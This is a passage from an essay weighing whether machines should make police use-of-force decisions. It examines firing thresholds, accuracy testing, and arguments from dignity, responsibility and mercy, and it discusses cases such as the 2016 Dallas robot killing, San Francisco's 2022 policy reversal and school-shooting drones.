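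Mental illness is harder to check. Confused speech may be a sign of it, but does not show whether the man will attack. Someone still has to judge how long to keep trying to get a response before treating his silence as a refusal, and that depends on how much danger the shopkeeper is in meanwhile. Human Rights Watch also warns that a biased system could treat people with disabilities as threatening.

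**Proportionality.** A programmer could write part of this test as a flat rule that the machine must not fire if the man threatens only himself, because killing him would protect nobody. The test is harder to apply if he might endanger the shopkeeper. Human Rights Watch says officers then consider such things as a suspect's background, mental state and demands, and it doubts that a machine could do the same in circumstances its designers did not foresee. A machine could estimate the chance that the shopkeeper will die, but the estimate does not settle how high that chance must be to justify killing the man.

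**Last resort.** The shopkeeper might be able to step inside and lock the door. The officers could back away, keep talking, or use a less-lethal weapon. A machine can detect whether the door is open and how far away help is, but deciding whether any of these options is promising enough to try first takes judgement. The Basic Principles emphasise training police in persuasion, negotiation and mediation, and Human Rights Watch sees little prospect at present of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a person can. However, a robot can wait in some situations where an officer would fear for their own life.

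### Weaknesses that better systems could remove

Human Rights Watch bases its doubts about machines' competence on argument and expert opinion, and gives no test results for current systems. Several of these doubts concern abilities that are improving quickly.

Conversation is the clearest example. In 2026 language models can hold a spoken conversation, keep an even tone and adapt to the answers they receive. The assistant that answers non-emergency calls in Sparks already does this. A machine could therefore probably talk to the man, but its ability to handle routine phone calls is little evidence that talking to it would calm him.

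Machine perception has also improved. Newer general-purpose models can process images and sound together and describe what is happening. They could plausibly notice that the man is wearing earphones or that the shopkeeper has moved inside. The complaint that video software finds objects but misses tone of voice and facial expression applies best to single-purpose detectors.

However, a model that can describe a scene may not be able to judge a threat. There is little published evidence comparing current models with officers on the same encounters. A useful test would include deaf people, people in crisis and people holding harmless objects, and would give the model only the information and time that an officer had. It would also have to report wrongful shootings separately from missed attacks, because a single accuracy score could hide a large number of either.

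Another objection is that a machine could not handle situations that nobody foresaw. Hartzog and colleagues argue that an algorithm requires its designers to make all contextual decisions in advance. They quote Plato's view that no law can prescribe what is best for everyone, because people and their actions differ so much. This describes the speeding programs well, but it is less true of a model that learns from examples, which can respond sensibly to a situation that no programmer listed. Human Rights Watch says that neither programming nor training could prepare a machine for everything that might happen at a protest. Police training cannot prepare officers for everything either, so the useful comparison is how well machines and officers cope with the unexpected.

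A model that learns from examples is harder to inspect than written rules. If a program ignores the first five miles per hour over the speed limit, a lawyer can read that tolerance in the code. A trained model may have a similar tolerance for a man with a knife, but engineers have to infer it by testing the model on many cases, and it may shift with details that should not matter, such as the man's clothes.

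The remaining question about competence is temperament. Human Rights Watch grants that a machine would not shoot out of fear or anger, but points out that it would also lack people's natural reluctance to kill. In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) are more optimistic. They want police reformers to consider robots, partly because robots could make policing more objective. A machine's restraint or aggression depends on its design. Designers could make a robot require much stronger or much weaker evidence of an attack than a frightened officer would before firing, and better technology does not settle which they should choose.

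### Choosing when to fire

Suppose a machine could estimate perfectly the probability, p, that the man is about to kill the shopkeeper. To keep the example simple, assume that shooting would certainly prevent the attack and that no other option is left. Let W be the harm of shooting him if he would not have attacked, and M the harm of holding fire if he would. Shooting then has the lower expected harm when

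p × M > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + M).

In the shooting game, players lost twice as many points for failing to shoot an armed man as for shooting an unarmed one. With those penalties, the formula's threshold for shooting is a one-in-three chance that the man is armed. Of the people shot at that threshold, two in three would be unarmed. Few people would accept this as a rule for real police. If a wrongful shooting counted as nine times worse than a missed attack, the threshold would rise to 90%.

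No sensor can supply the values of W and M. Officers must also weigh the two errors against each other, but they do not have to express that balance as a number, and different officers weigh the errors differently. If the number were explicit, legislators and the public could debate it before anyone is shot. But a single number leaves out much of the law, including the last-resort test, which requires the machine to compare shooting with every other option, each with its own chance of success.

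American law gives a programmer little help in choosing a numerical threshold for firing. The *Graham* test marks out a range of decisions that a court may later accept, but it doesn't specify when to fire. After Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot in 2016, the law professor Elizabeth Joh pointed out that the legal framework assumes a human is making decisions about immediate threats. She asked what "objectively reasonable" robotic force would look like (Stanford CIS, *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*).

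A legislature could get round the problem by changing the law to suit the machine, and Asaro notes that some people have argued for revising the rules on force in light of robotics. It could, for example, allow a machine to shoot anyone who holds a blade within five metres of another person and ignores two spoken warnings. Sensors could check every part of that rule. But if the man outside the shops were deaf and walked towards the shopkeeper to ask for help, a machine that followed the rule perfectly could kill him.

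This kind of substitution can easily happen, as it did in baseball. Wang and colleagues found that fans praised the automated system for making correct calls even though its strike zone was not the one in the rulebook. They argue that people should treat such a system as the rule itself, not as an approximation of it, and judge it partly by the experience of those subject to it. Baseball players can get used to a slightly different zone, but a simplified rule on lethal force could permit killings that the original rule forbids.

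### Testing a decision that police rarely make

Even after legislators chose a standard, police would need evidence that the machine met it. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, puts the burden of proof on those who want to use autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, the committee says states should not develop or use such weapons if they lack human compassion and judgement, unless it is established that their use respects the right to life.

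High accuracy may not be enough when real attacks are rare. Suppose police deal with 10,000 people holding knives and 100 of them are about to attack someone. A machine that classifies 99% of each group correctly would identify 99 of the 100 attackers, but it would also misclassify 99 of the other 9,900 people as attackers. If it shot everyone it classified as an attacker, half of the people it shot would not have been about to attack anyone.

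Showing that the error rate is much lower takes many tests. If a machine has a probability e of wrongly shooting someone in each encounter, its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a wrongful shooting is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that e is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 consecutive encounters without a wrongful shooting. The encounters would also have to resemble those the machine will meet in use. A major software update could change the machine's behaviour enough to require new tests.

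Major League Baseball could refine its system over thousands of minor-league pitches because a bad call there does little harm. Police cannot test a lethal machine that way, but they could use simulations with actors who are told whether their character will attack. Testers would then know the correct answer, which is often unclear in real encounters. But an actor following a script may not behave like someone who is psychotic or terrified, and a machine could learn to rely on habits of acting that have nothing to do with danger.

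Recordings of real encounters offer another partial test. Testers could show body-camera footage of people with knives to a model and record, moment by moment, whether it would fire. Police end many tense encounters without shooting anyone, and if the model would have fired in one where nobody was hurt, it would have killed someone unnecessarily. This could provide many tests for wrongful shootings without putting anyone at risk.

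The recordings are less useful for missed attacks, which are rarer. They also show only how people behaved towards an officer. If the model would have fired or given a different command, the footage after that point doesn't show what would have happened. Testing the model on a recording of the man outside the shops could show whether it would have shot him while the officer was still talking, but not whether he would have put the knife down for a robot.

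Defenders of automation can fairly reply that no police force tests its recruits on 30,000 encounters before giving them a gun. If officers would do worse on the same recordings, refusing to use the machine could also lead to deaths. But one officer's bad judgement affects only the people they meet, while a software fault could recur in every city that uses the software. This wider risk justifies requiring stronger evidence for a machine than for a single recruit, though it does not make that evidence impossible to obtain.

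## If a machine decided as well as an officer, would a human still have to decide?

Doubts about machines' competence may shrink as the technology improves, so a permanent rule that a person must decide needs another justification. Philosophers and human rights lawyers have offered several arguments that would apply even to a machine that never panicked and rarely made mistakes. Most of them wrote about war, and some of their arguments are stronger or weaker when applied to killings by police. We can test these arguments by assuming that a machine makes fewer mistakes than officers do.

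### Ten wrongful deaths against six

Imagine a city whose officers wrongly kill ten people a year. In the same encounters, a machine would protect just as many people from attack and wrongly kill six. Consequentialists, who judge a choice by its results, would reason as follows:

1. A wrongful death is equally bad whether a person or a machine causes it.
2. If nothing else differs, police should use whichever decider causes fewer wrongful deaths.
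3. The machine causes fewer.
4. The machine should therefore decide.

On this view, keeping officers in charge costs four lives a year.

Someone who accepts this reasoning may still want to know who the six are, since they might not be among the ten whom officers would have killed. Suppose the city has two districts of equal size and officers wrongly kill five people in each. If the machine wrongly kills three in each, everybody is safer. If it kills nobody in the first district and six people in the second, the total is still six, but residents of the second are in more danger than before. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some autonomous weapons, but they think the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly, so a lower total would not be enough for them.

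Heyns rejected the whole approach in the 2014 report to the United Nations, writing that human rights are about more than "counting bodies" and that a person's dignity should not be traded for a net saving of lives. Anyone who agrees has to identify a wrong in using the machine that is separate from its errors and serious enough to justify four more deaths a year.

### Dignity

In a 2017 article about war, Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the question of whether machines can choose targets properly from the question of whether they should. Better technology could settle only the first. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, recommend that campaigners emphasise dignity partly because that argument is less open to "technological fixes". Human Rights Watch likewise maintains that its concern about dignity would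 remain even if the machines made no errors. The argument runs:

1. Every person has inherent worth, and whoever kills a person must take that worth into account.
2. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth or what its loss means.
3. A machine that kills someone therefore wrongs that person, even if an officer could rightly have fired.

Heyns supports the first premise with two legal comparisons. Human rights bodies widely condemn mandatory death sentences, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die and no judge may consider the individual. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. In both cases, officials had decided in the abstract that a category of people could die. Heyns sees the same fault in programming a weapon to kill whoever later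 meets its criteria.

Heyns considers the objection stronger in policing than in war. Soldiers may attack people for belonging to an enemy force. The 2014 report points out that police have a much stronger duty to consider each person's circumstances, including their intentions. It adds that unmanned systems usually cannot capture anyone, which leaves force as their only option. In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, wrote that officers at a protest must "remain personally in control" of any force. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN Human Rights Committee took a similar position on lethal force in 2020, saying that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at protests.

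The two legal comparisons are weaker than they first appear. A mandatory sentence ignores the individual, whereas the machine in the example assesses the individual at least as accurately as an officer would. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) makes a related argument about war, that a process which reliably reaches the results the law requires must be responding to the considerations behind the law, and so can hardly be arbitrary. The German case concerned innocent passengers, and the court accepted in the same judgment that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because they had created the danger themselves. A man about to stab a shopkeeper is much more like those attackers than like the passengers.

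It is also unclear whether a machine's victim is worse off than an officer's. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, Birnbacher (2016) describes dignity as a concept open to many interpretations. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, says Birnbacher ties it to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means to other people's ends. Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread, but denies that they demean people simply because no human makes the decision.

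Birnbacher writes about war, but the same doubt arises about police killings. A terrified officer who shoots a man after misreading a movement has probably given no more thought to the value of the man's life than a machine that shoots after the same misreading. If the officer fired because the man was Black, the killing also expressed a contempt that the machine could not feel, although a biased machine could still treat Black people worse. Roberto Felix had two seconds on the doorsill of Ashtian Barnes's car before he fired. A rule that every killer must first reflect on the victim's worth would condemn many human shootings too.

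Defenders of the argument can answer that the terrified officer was at least capable of recognising the man's worth. The public can demand that recognition from officers, train them to give it and blame them when they don't. On this account, the city does wrong by choosing to send something that could never give it. Sharkey describes a 2018 report for the Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, that separates two versions of the argument, one about the rights of the person who dies and the other about the duty of whoever kills to exercise judgement. The version about duty still holds when the machine is compared with the terrified officer. But it protects the city's moral standing more than it protects the residents, four of whom would die each year as a result.

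The dignity argument may also apply to too much or too little. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* observes that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that if such weapons killed more precisely and spared people a slow death, dignity might even count in their favour. Sharkey supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, because other weapons and technologies also compromise it.

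### Moral rules and right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, try to give a stronger justification for the common aversion to autonomous weapons. They offer two arguments, one about whether a machine could reach the right moral answer and one about what would be missing if it did.

The argument about reaching the right answer has three premises: a decision to kill takes moral judgement, no set of rules can capture moral judgement, and a machine can only follow rules. If all three are true, a machine will sooner or later make a moral mistake that a person of good judgement would avoid.

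Particularism, the view that a fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another, supports the claim that rules cannot capture moral judgement. For example, the presence of a suspect's young daughter is usually a reason not to shoot him, but if he is about to stab her, it is a reason to shoot. Generalists reply that a single principle, such as protecting the child, explains both verdicts. Particularists expect every such principle to give the wrong answer in some case, and think a good judge needs sensitivity to particular situations that no list of principles can replace.

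If the generalists are right, a correct moral code exists in principle, and a machine could follow it once somebody discovered it. Particularism would rule out a machine that works through a written list of rules, but not obviously one that learns from thousands of cases without anyone stating the principle behind them, since particularists think people learn moral judgement in much the same way. Purves and colleagues could answer that real judgement takes practical wisdom or conscious experience, which such a model lacks. That is a reason to expect the model to make moral mistakes, and so to doubt that a machine could decide better than officers. If a machine does decide better than officers, its lack of wisdom has not made its decisions worse than theirs.

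The argument about reasons is different, because it applies to a machine that always gets the answer right:

1. Killing is morally acceptable only if the killer acts for the right reasons, such as protecting someone's life.
2. To act for a reason, one must have beliefs and desires, or be able to see a fact as a reason.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. A killing by a machine is therefore morally defective, even when an officer should have fired.

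To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopath who wants to become a soldier and would obey every rule of war without caring about anybody. They expect most people to object to sending such a person to kill, and they see no relevant difference between the sociopath and a machine. A police force might feel similarly uneasy about a recruit who passed every exam but felt nothing for the public.

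Zając replies that people cannot help suspecting that a real sociopath will eventually break the rules, even if the example rules this out. Zając also separates the value of an action from the credit the agent deserves for it. A sociopath who rescues a hostage may deserve no praise, but nobody would tell him to leave the hostage to die. At most, they could sensibly say that he should do the same thing and feel differently about it. The *Graham* test in American law similarly disregards an officer's motives when judging police force. Keeping officers in charge therefore does not guarantee good motives, although the test does not show that motives are morally irrelevant.

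The second and third premises depend on what it takes to be a moral agent, meaning someone who can act rightly or wrongly. Some philosophers think moral agency requires consciousness. Functionalists define mental states by what those states do, so a machine that detected danger to the shopkeeper and chose its actions to protect the shopkeeper might count as acting for that reason. If functionalists are right, the argument fails for a sufficiently capable machine. Even if they are wrong, the argument's supporters still have to explain why the machine's reasons matter more than those of the people who built and deployed it, who may have wanted to protect life.

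Zając says that Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh their objections. They could therefore agree that the machine's killings lack something morally important and still let it decide in the imagined city, because it would save four people a year.

### Responsibility

A machine that cannot act for reasons is also hard to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does. The maker of a machine that goes on learning in use cannot fully predict its behaviour, and neither can its operator. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the problem into an argument against autonomous weapons in war:

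1. Using lethal force is acceptable only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmers cannot be, if they gave honest warnings about a system whose choices they could not predict.
3. The commander cannot be, because the weapon chose the target.
4. The machine cannot be, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Using the weapon is therefore unacceptable.

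Heyns gives the first premise a legal basis. Under human rights law, a state violates the right to life when it kills someone arbitrarily, and violates it again if it fails to hold anyone to account for the killing. If nobody can be held to account for a machine's decision, each wrongful death would involve a second violation.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the third premise, arguing that a commander who can decide whether to deploy the weapon has some control over whether it does harm, even without choosing the target. Similarly, the police chief who deploys the machine in the example can foresee about six wrongful deaths a year, though not who will die. If the chief had ignored a warning that the machine misread deaf people, few would hesitate to blame the chief when it killed one. Simpson and Müller also hold public authorities responsible, which they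 think have a duty to regulate how companies design and build such machines.

These replies work best when somebody has been careless. Suppose instead that the legislature set a sensible standard, the manufacturer met it, the chief followed every rule, and the machine still killed a harmless man. The chief is responsible for a policy that saves lives overall, but that is not the same as being guilty of this man's death. If his mother asks who killed him, the city can only point to a policy or several committees. Heyns warns that when responsibility is spread across everyone, in effect nobody has it. The city could order an officer to approve every shot, but without real control the officer would only be there to take the blame.

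Engineers might try to make the machine itself answerable. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will need to respond appropriately to blame, because they will sometimes make mistakes and need to improve. A police machine of this kind might stop repeating a mistake, but the mother would still not see anyone accept guilt for the death.

Police accountability already has gaps, however. When Edward Garner's father sued over the Memphis shooting, an appeals court found that Elton Hymon did not have to pay damages personally, because he had relied in good faith on the Tennessee statute. The doctrine behind that ruling, qualified immunity, protects American officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. *Graham* and *McCann* also excuse some honest mistakes about danger. A family can therefore lose someone who posed no danger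 and find that no individual is liable.

Human Rights Watch replies that people can at least understand and face the consequences of what they do. An officer can give evidence, feel remorse and go to prison. A legislature could make officers more accountable by changing the immunity rules, but no reform could make a machine feel guilt. A legislature could, however, make the city compensate the family for every wrongful killing by a machine, without proof of fault, and require the machine to record everything it detected before it fired. Some families would get more money and information than they do now, but they would lose the possibility of condemning the person who pulled the trigger. The argument from responsibility has force against the machine to the extent that this possibility is worth having.

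### Mercy and refusal

An officer can decline to shoot when the law would allow it. Heyns describes two barriers to killing in war. The law must permit it, and then a human being must think it warranted in that particular case. A soldier may find a killing "lawful, but it's awful" and hold fire. In December 1943, the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber, chose not to shoot it down and escorted it to safety. The argument from mercy is that a machine built to fire whenever the law allows would remove the second barrier, and with it the target's hope of being spared.

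The legal standard determines how much room police have for mercy. The UN's Basic Principles leave little, because they already make intentional killing a last resort. If an officer took pity on the man outside the shops just as he lunged at the shopkeeper, the shopkeeper might die as a result. Zając finds the same problem in war. Near the end of the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant chose not to fire artillery at a mass of retreating Confederates, and his own soldiers then had to fight the men he had spared. Officers may accept more danger to themselves for a suspect's sake, but they have a much weaker claim to accept it on a bystander's behalf.

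American law gives officers more discretion, because a court may accept a shooting as reasonable even if a safer option existed. An officer who stays behind a car and talks for another minute may save a life that the law did not require anyone to save. A machine that fired whenever the law allowed would kill people whom patient officers now spare. Heyns expects commercial pressure to push military machines in that direction. A legislature could prevent this by holding police machines to a stricter rule than officers. The rule would also apply to every suspect, whereas an officer's mercy may depend on whether the suspect reminds the officer of a brother.

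A stricter rule would not replace an officer's ability to refuse an order. Zając discusses an argument by the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus that autonomous weapons would remove conscientious objection, because a machine always attacks once it has identified a target. The same worry applies to policing. A government that wants to fire on a peaceful crowd now needs many officers to obey, and some may refuse. With armed machines, it would need only the few people who control the software. Engineers could program the machines to reject unlawful orders, but anyone able to update the software could remove that safeguard.

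Zając accepts that complete obedience is a valid concern, but classifies it as a point about consequences rather than dignity. Consequentialists therefore cannot dismiss it as a matter of feeling. The comparison of ten deaths with six covers only ordinary years, not rare disasters. If arming the machines raised the yearly chance of a massacre of 500 people by one percentage point, it would add an expected 0.01 × 500 = 5 deaths a year, more than the four lives that the machine saves. Nobody knows the real probability, and it might be far lower in a stable democracy, but a city that counted only wrongful shootings by its own police would miss this risk.

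This argument supports keeping the use of force dependent on many people's cooperation more than it supports the idea that each shooting is better because a person chose it.

### A general right to a human decision

Some lawyers would give people a right to a human decision whenever the state does something serious to them. European data protection law already includes a version of this right. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines four justifications for it: that humans decide more accurately overall, that individuals have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machine decisions lack proper reasoning or attention to the individual, and that automation harms people other than the person being judged. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

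A machine is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of the people it gives a 90% chance of attacking, nine in ten would attack. Calibration is a useful requirement, but somebody would still have to choose how high the probability must be before firing.

Huq's critique leaves open a narrower right to a human decision that applies only to lethal force. Part of the case for it is that explanation and appeal can make up for the lack of a human decision about bail or benefits, but cannot help someone who is already dead. By itself, though, that is a reason to insist on the most accurate decision the first time, which the machine makes in the example. A human decision also does not guarantee a hearing. The man outside the shops may get a chance to explain himself if the officer talks to him, but he gets none if the officer fires on arrival.

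Heyns draws a comparison with courts, and thinks people would refuse to let computers hand down sentences even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a judge's, because justice is a human affair. Many people share that intuition, but the reason for it is unclear. They may find it hard to set aside doubts about a computer's accuracy, even when asked to for the sake of the example. Anyone who relies on the intuition also has to accept that it would forbid automated prison sentences as well as automated killings.

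### Weighing the objections against four lives

In reply to the life-saving argument, Heyns says that societies do not always choose the safest option. They forbid torture even where it might save lives, and they limit mass surveillance to protect privacy. These examples show that saving more lives is not always decisive, but they fit the police case poorly. A ban on torture protects the people who would be tortured, whereas a ban on the machine would leave the people most likely to face police guns at greater risk of wrongful death. If every resident of the city ran the same risk and cared only about surviving, all of them would choose the machine.

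In the 2017 article, Heyns argues that autonomous killing also damages the dignity of the people in whose name it happens, because they give up moral choice and responsibility for the result. The public therefore has its own reason to want a human decision, apart from the preferences of possible victims. It is less clear that this reason justifies letting four more people die each year, particularly if most of them are poor or minority residents who have little influence over the policy.

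A less absolute view is that a human decision is valuable, but that preventing enough wrongful deaths would outweigh its value. If officers would wrongly kill ten people and the machine nine, the loss of responsibility and the danger of total obedience could easily justify keeping officers. If the machine would wrongly kill nobody, the case for officers would rest almost entirely on the risk of abuse, or on a conviction that the machine's lawful killings are wrong in themselves. If it would wrongly kill six, reasonable people could disagree. The arguments about dignity and right reasons don't establish how many wrongful deaths to accept for the sake of human judgement, so a city that adopted this view would have to decide for itself.

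### Killings, arrests and fines

Anyone who wants to automate fines but not killing needs to know how far each argument extends.

| Argument | Killing | Arrest | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Applies fully | Applies where the machine uses force or must weigh competing values | Barely applies |
| Right reasons | Applies fully | Applies if detaining someone also requires the right reasons | Weak |
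| Responsibility | Applies fully, as nobody can repair the loss | Weaker, as the city can release and compensate the person | Refunds largely meet it |
| Mercy and refusal | Strongest where the law permits unnecessary force, or a government may abuse it | Applies, especially to mass arrests | Written allowances and appeals largely meet it |
| General right to a human decision | Applies | Applies | Applies if the fine is serious enough |

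The claim that whoever takes a life must understand its value is the only one about dignity that is limited to killing. Heyns's example of the striking mineworkers extends the objection to less-lethal force. Saxon (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that regular use of autonomous weapons in policing violates dignity, and freedom of thought and expression, where the situation calls for an assessment of complex values. By that reasoning, which depends on the kind of judgement a decision requires, it would be easier to justify letting a machine issue a speeding ticket than letting it decide whether to break up a demonstration, even if nobody at the demonstration was likely to die.

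Arrests are the hardest case for anyone who would let machines make any police decision except the decision to kill. Someone wrongly arrested can lose a job or spend a night in a cell, and a later apology does not undo either. But the person is still alive to complain, and a court can examine what happened and order compensation. People who object to automated killing because it is irreversible can therefore accept some automated arrest decisions. This is much harder for people who object because machines cannot act for moral reasons.

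## Should police use force through robots and drones?

On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers, then barricaded himself in a building. When negotiations failed, police attached an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered the robot towards him and detonated the explosive. American police had never killed anyone with a robot before, and according to the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, they have not done so since.

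People chose the target, the weapon and the moment, and the robot only carried the explosive. The killing is therefore acceptable to anyone who requires only that a human decide. It still alarmed many people who did not object to that decision, because the robot let officers kill a man who could not reach them. Distance and autonomy are separate issues, since a police force could adopt either without the other.

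### A robot has no life to defend

Many police shootings are acts of self-defence, and that justification changes when the officer is not there:

1. An officer may kill to stop an imminent threat to their own life or someone else's.
2. A robot has no life to lose, and its operator is out of danger.
3. Police may therefore kill through a robot only to protect some other person.
4. If no other person is in immediate danger, they should wait.

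Under the formula for when to fire, the threshold is higher when an attack threatens a robot instead of an officer. If a wrongful shooting counts as nine times as bad as a missed attack that kills an officer, the threshold is a 90% chance of attack. If the attack would destroy a robot instead, and that loss counts as a hundredth of an officer's death, the threshold becomes 9 / (9 + 0.01), or about 99.9%, so in practice the operator should let the man destroy the robot.

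Dallas is a hard case because people disagree about whether anyone else was in immediate danger. Police chief David Brown said other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. One reply is that officers faced that danger only if they went in after the gunman, and they could have kept him cornered until he surrendered or fell asleep. Heyns measures an immediate threat in "seconds, not hours", and the stand-off lasted hours. But the officers who kept him cornered were also at risk, and he claimed to have planted bombs. Whether the killing was necessary depends largely on whether those officers could have moved to safer positions without letting him escape.

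The argument for waiting is much weaker when an attacker is firing at a crowd or holding a knife to a hostage, because victims can die during the delay whether or not an officer is in danger. In 2022, an attacker killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Officers reached the building within minutes but took 77 minutes to confront and kill him. An expendable machine could have gone in first.

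The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the related argument that a military robot need not shoot first, because it feels no fear and has no drive to protect itself. It can risk being hit while it checks whether a person is a threat. Arkin uses this to defend autonomous weapons, but most of the benefit comes from keeping the operator at a distance. A remote-controlled robot can wait just as long, and its operator has no reason to fear for their own life. The operator may still panic when a hostage or colleague is in danger, so autonomy might add some benefit, but much less than comparing an autonomous robot with a frightened officer suggests.

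Heyns concludes from the same fact that the more control the police have over a situation, the stricter their legal duties become. An officer who turns a corner and meets a man with a gun may have to guess. But an operator behind a wall may have time to consult a negotiator, try a loudspeaker and send the robot closer for a better look, and so has less excuse for a wrong guess.

American law does not clearly impose this stricter duty. The *Graham* test allows for split-second judgements by an officer on the scene, but a robot's operator may be neither rushed nor on the scene. A court could consider the extra time as one of the circumstances and expect more of the operator, but a legislature would have to enact Heyns's rule to guarantee it.

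### The view through a camera

Distance gives operators more time but can leave them with less information. A robot's camera shows part of a room, often from knee height. The operator may not hear where a voice comes from or notice someone moving at the edge of the scene, and a weak radio link can delay or freeze the picture. If a man with a knife is threatening a shopkeeper who then slips indoors, an operator whose camera is fixed on the knife might miss the escape, while an officer on the pavement might see it at once.

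A remote view can also be better than an officer's view at the scene. Police1 describes a Dallas call in which a drone pilot saw that a reported gun was a mobile phone. A robot can also move to a spot that would be too dangerous for an officer. Neither view is always better, so police would have to compare them in each kind of encounter.

Critics worry just as much that distance weakens the operator's restraint. The Policing Project reports the concern that police may use force more readily when a person appears as a figure on a screen. It also mentions the risks of weapons misfiring and systems being hacked. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, warns in CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* that officers who make life-or-death decisions from a distance "may not appreciate the gravity of what they're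 doing".

This fear is plausible, but American police have killed with a robot only once, which is too little experience to test it. The Policing Project asks for research on the question before police use such machines. Unarmed police drones offer some indirect evidence, since their supporters also expect them to make encounters calmer. World Journal's *警用無人機遍布加州天空 隱私危機掀民怨* reports that a February 2026 study from the University of California, Berkeley found that drones shorten response times, but found no evidence so far that they reduce police shootings or other uses of force. Drones may still make encounters calmer, but a city cannot assume that more distance will lead to less force.

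### The neglect of less-lethal force

Alexander Blanchard argued in 2023 that people debating police robots have borrowed their questions from the debate about robots in war, along with the assumption that force means killing. Soldiers may generally kill enemy fighters on sight, so people who write about military robots ask who or what should choose the target. For police, killing is a rare exception, and most of the force they use involves hands, handcuffs, pepper spray or electric-shock weapons such as the Taser. A debate about whether robots may kill can easily leave out the kinds of force that police robots are most likely to use.

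The law also treats less-lethal weapons differently in war and in policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against their own citizens. Rules written for soldiers can therefore be a poor guide for police.

Blanchard's point matters because the self-defence argument puts much weaker limits on less-lethal force. Police may use some force against a person who endangers nobody, for example to arrest someone who refuses to leave a building. That justification still applies when the officer is out of danger, but the officer no longer faces the risk of injury that might have persuaded them to keep talking.

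Supporters of armed robots think the same distance can save lives, because an officer who can use a Taser or pepper spray from safety has less need of a gun. Whether they are right depends on which encounters police use the robots in. Suppose a city's officers kill ten people a year in stand-offs, and robots with Tasers would prevent five of those deaths. Police also use the robots to shock 200 people a year whom officers would otherwise have talked into surrendering. If one shock in a hundred is fatal, two of those people die, so the robots prevent three deaths a year overall. The other 198 people survive a shock they did not need.

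People would disagree about whether to accept that exchange, but assessing it requires counting more than the shootings that the robots prevent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects this kind of growth. It says police technology tends to spread from extreme circumstances to everyday ones, and cites military-grade drones flying over protests.

### San Francisco's reversal and Axon's Taser drone

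In 2022 San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, considered a policy that would have let police kill with robots. The matter came to a public vote because a 2021 California law required police forces to get local approval for certain military equipment, including drones. The police had no robots with guns, but they wanted permission to attach explosives to their existing robots, as Dallas police had done, when lives were at risk and other options would not work.

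The supervisors approved the policy in November by eight votes to three. About a week later they reversed the decision after what Gizmodo called a fierce public backlash. San Francisco became the first American city to change its policy to ban deadly force by robot. The ban does not cover less-lethal force, an omission one would expect from Blanchard's argument.

Axon, which makes the Taser, had already met similar opposition. Shortly after the Uvalde killings, it announced plans for a Taser-equipped drone to stop school shooters. Nine members of its ethics board resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. In June 2026, EFF still cited the pause as an example of what public opposition could achieve, but warned that another company had taken up the idea.

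### Drones against school shooters

That company is Campus Guardian Angel, a startup in Austin, Texas. Its drones wait in boxes in school corridors. When a member of staff presses an alarm, pilots in Austin fly them towards the attacker, using onboard cameras and detailed maps of the building. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, reported in May that eight schools in Florida and Georgia would try the system, with about $550,000 from each state. That comes to nearly $140,000 a school. Deltona High School in Florida, which has 1,700 students, planned to install 39 drones. By October it had done so and was the first school to try them, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*

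People control the drones, which carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel and can ram a person at speed. In Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), the company describes when its operators talk and when they use force. If a student is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators try to persuade the student over a two-way radio to put it down. If someone is already shooting, they ram the shooter or use pepper gel without trying to talk first. Co-founder Bill King says people often ask whether artificial intelligence flies the drones and are reassured to hear that it does not.

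Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes how the team in Austin divides the work. One person tracks the attacker, another searches the school's video cameras for the best views, and a tactical commander, usually with hostage-rescue experience, works alongside the pilots. Others talk to teachers and to police on the scene. The company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and disable them within 60.

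A school shooting is about the best case for using force through a machine. Children are in immediate danger, and more may die in the minutes police often take to arrive. A drone that carries no gun is also less likely to kill a student by mistake than an officer who fires down a crowded corridor. The main doubt is whether such drones work.

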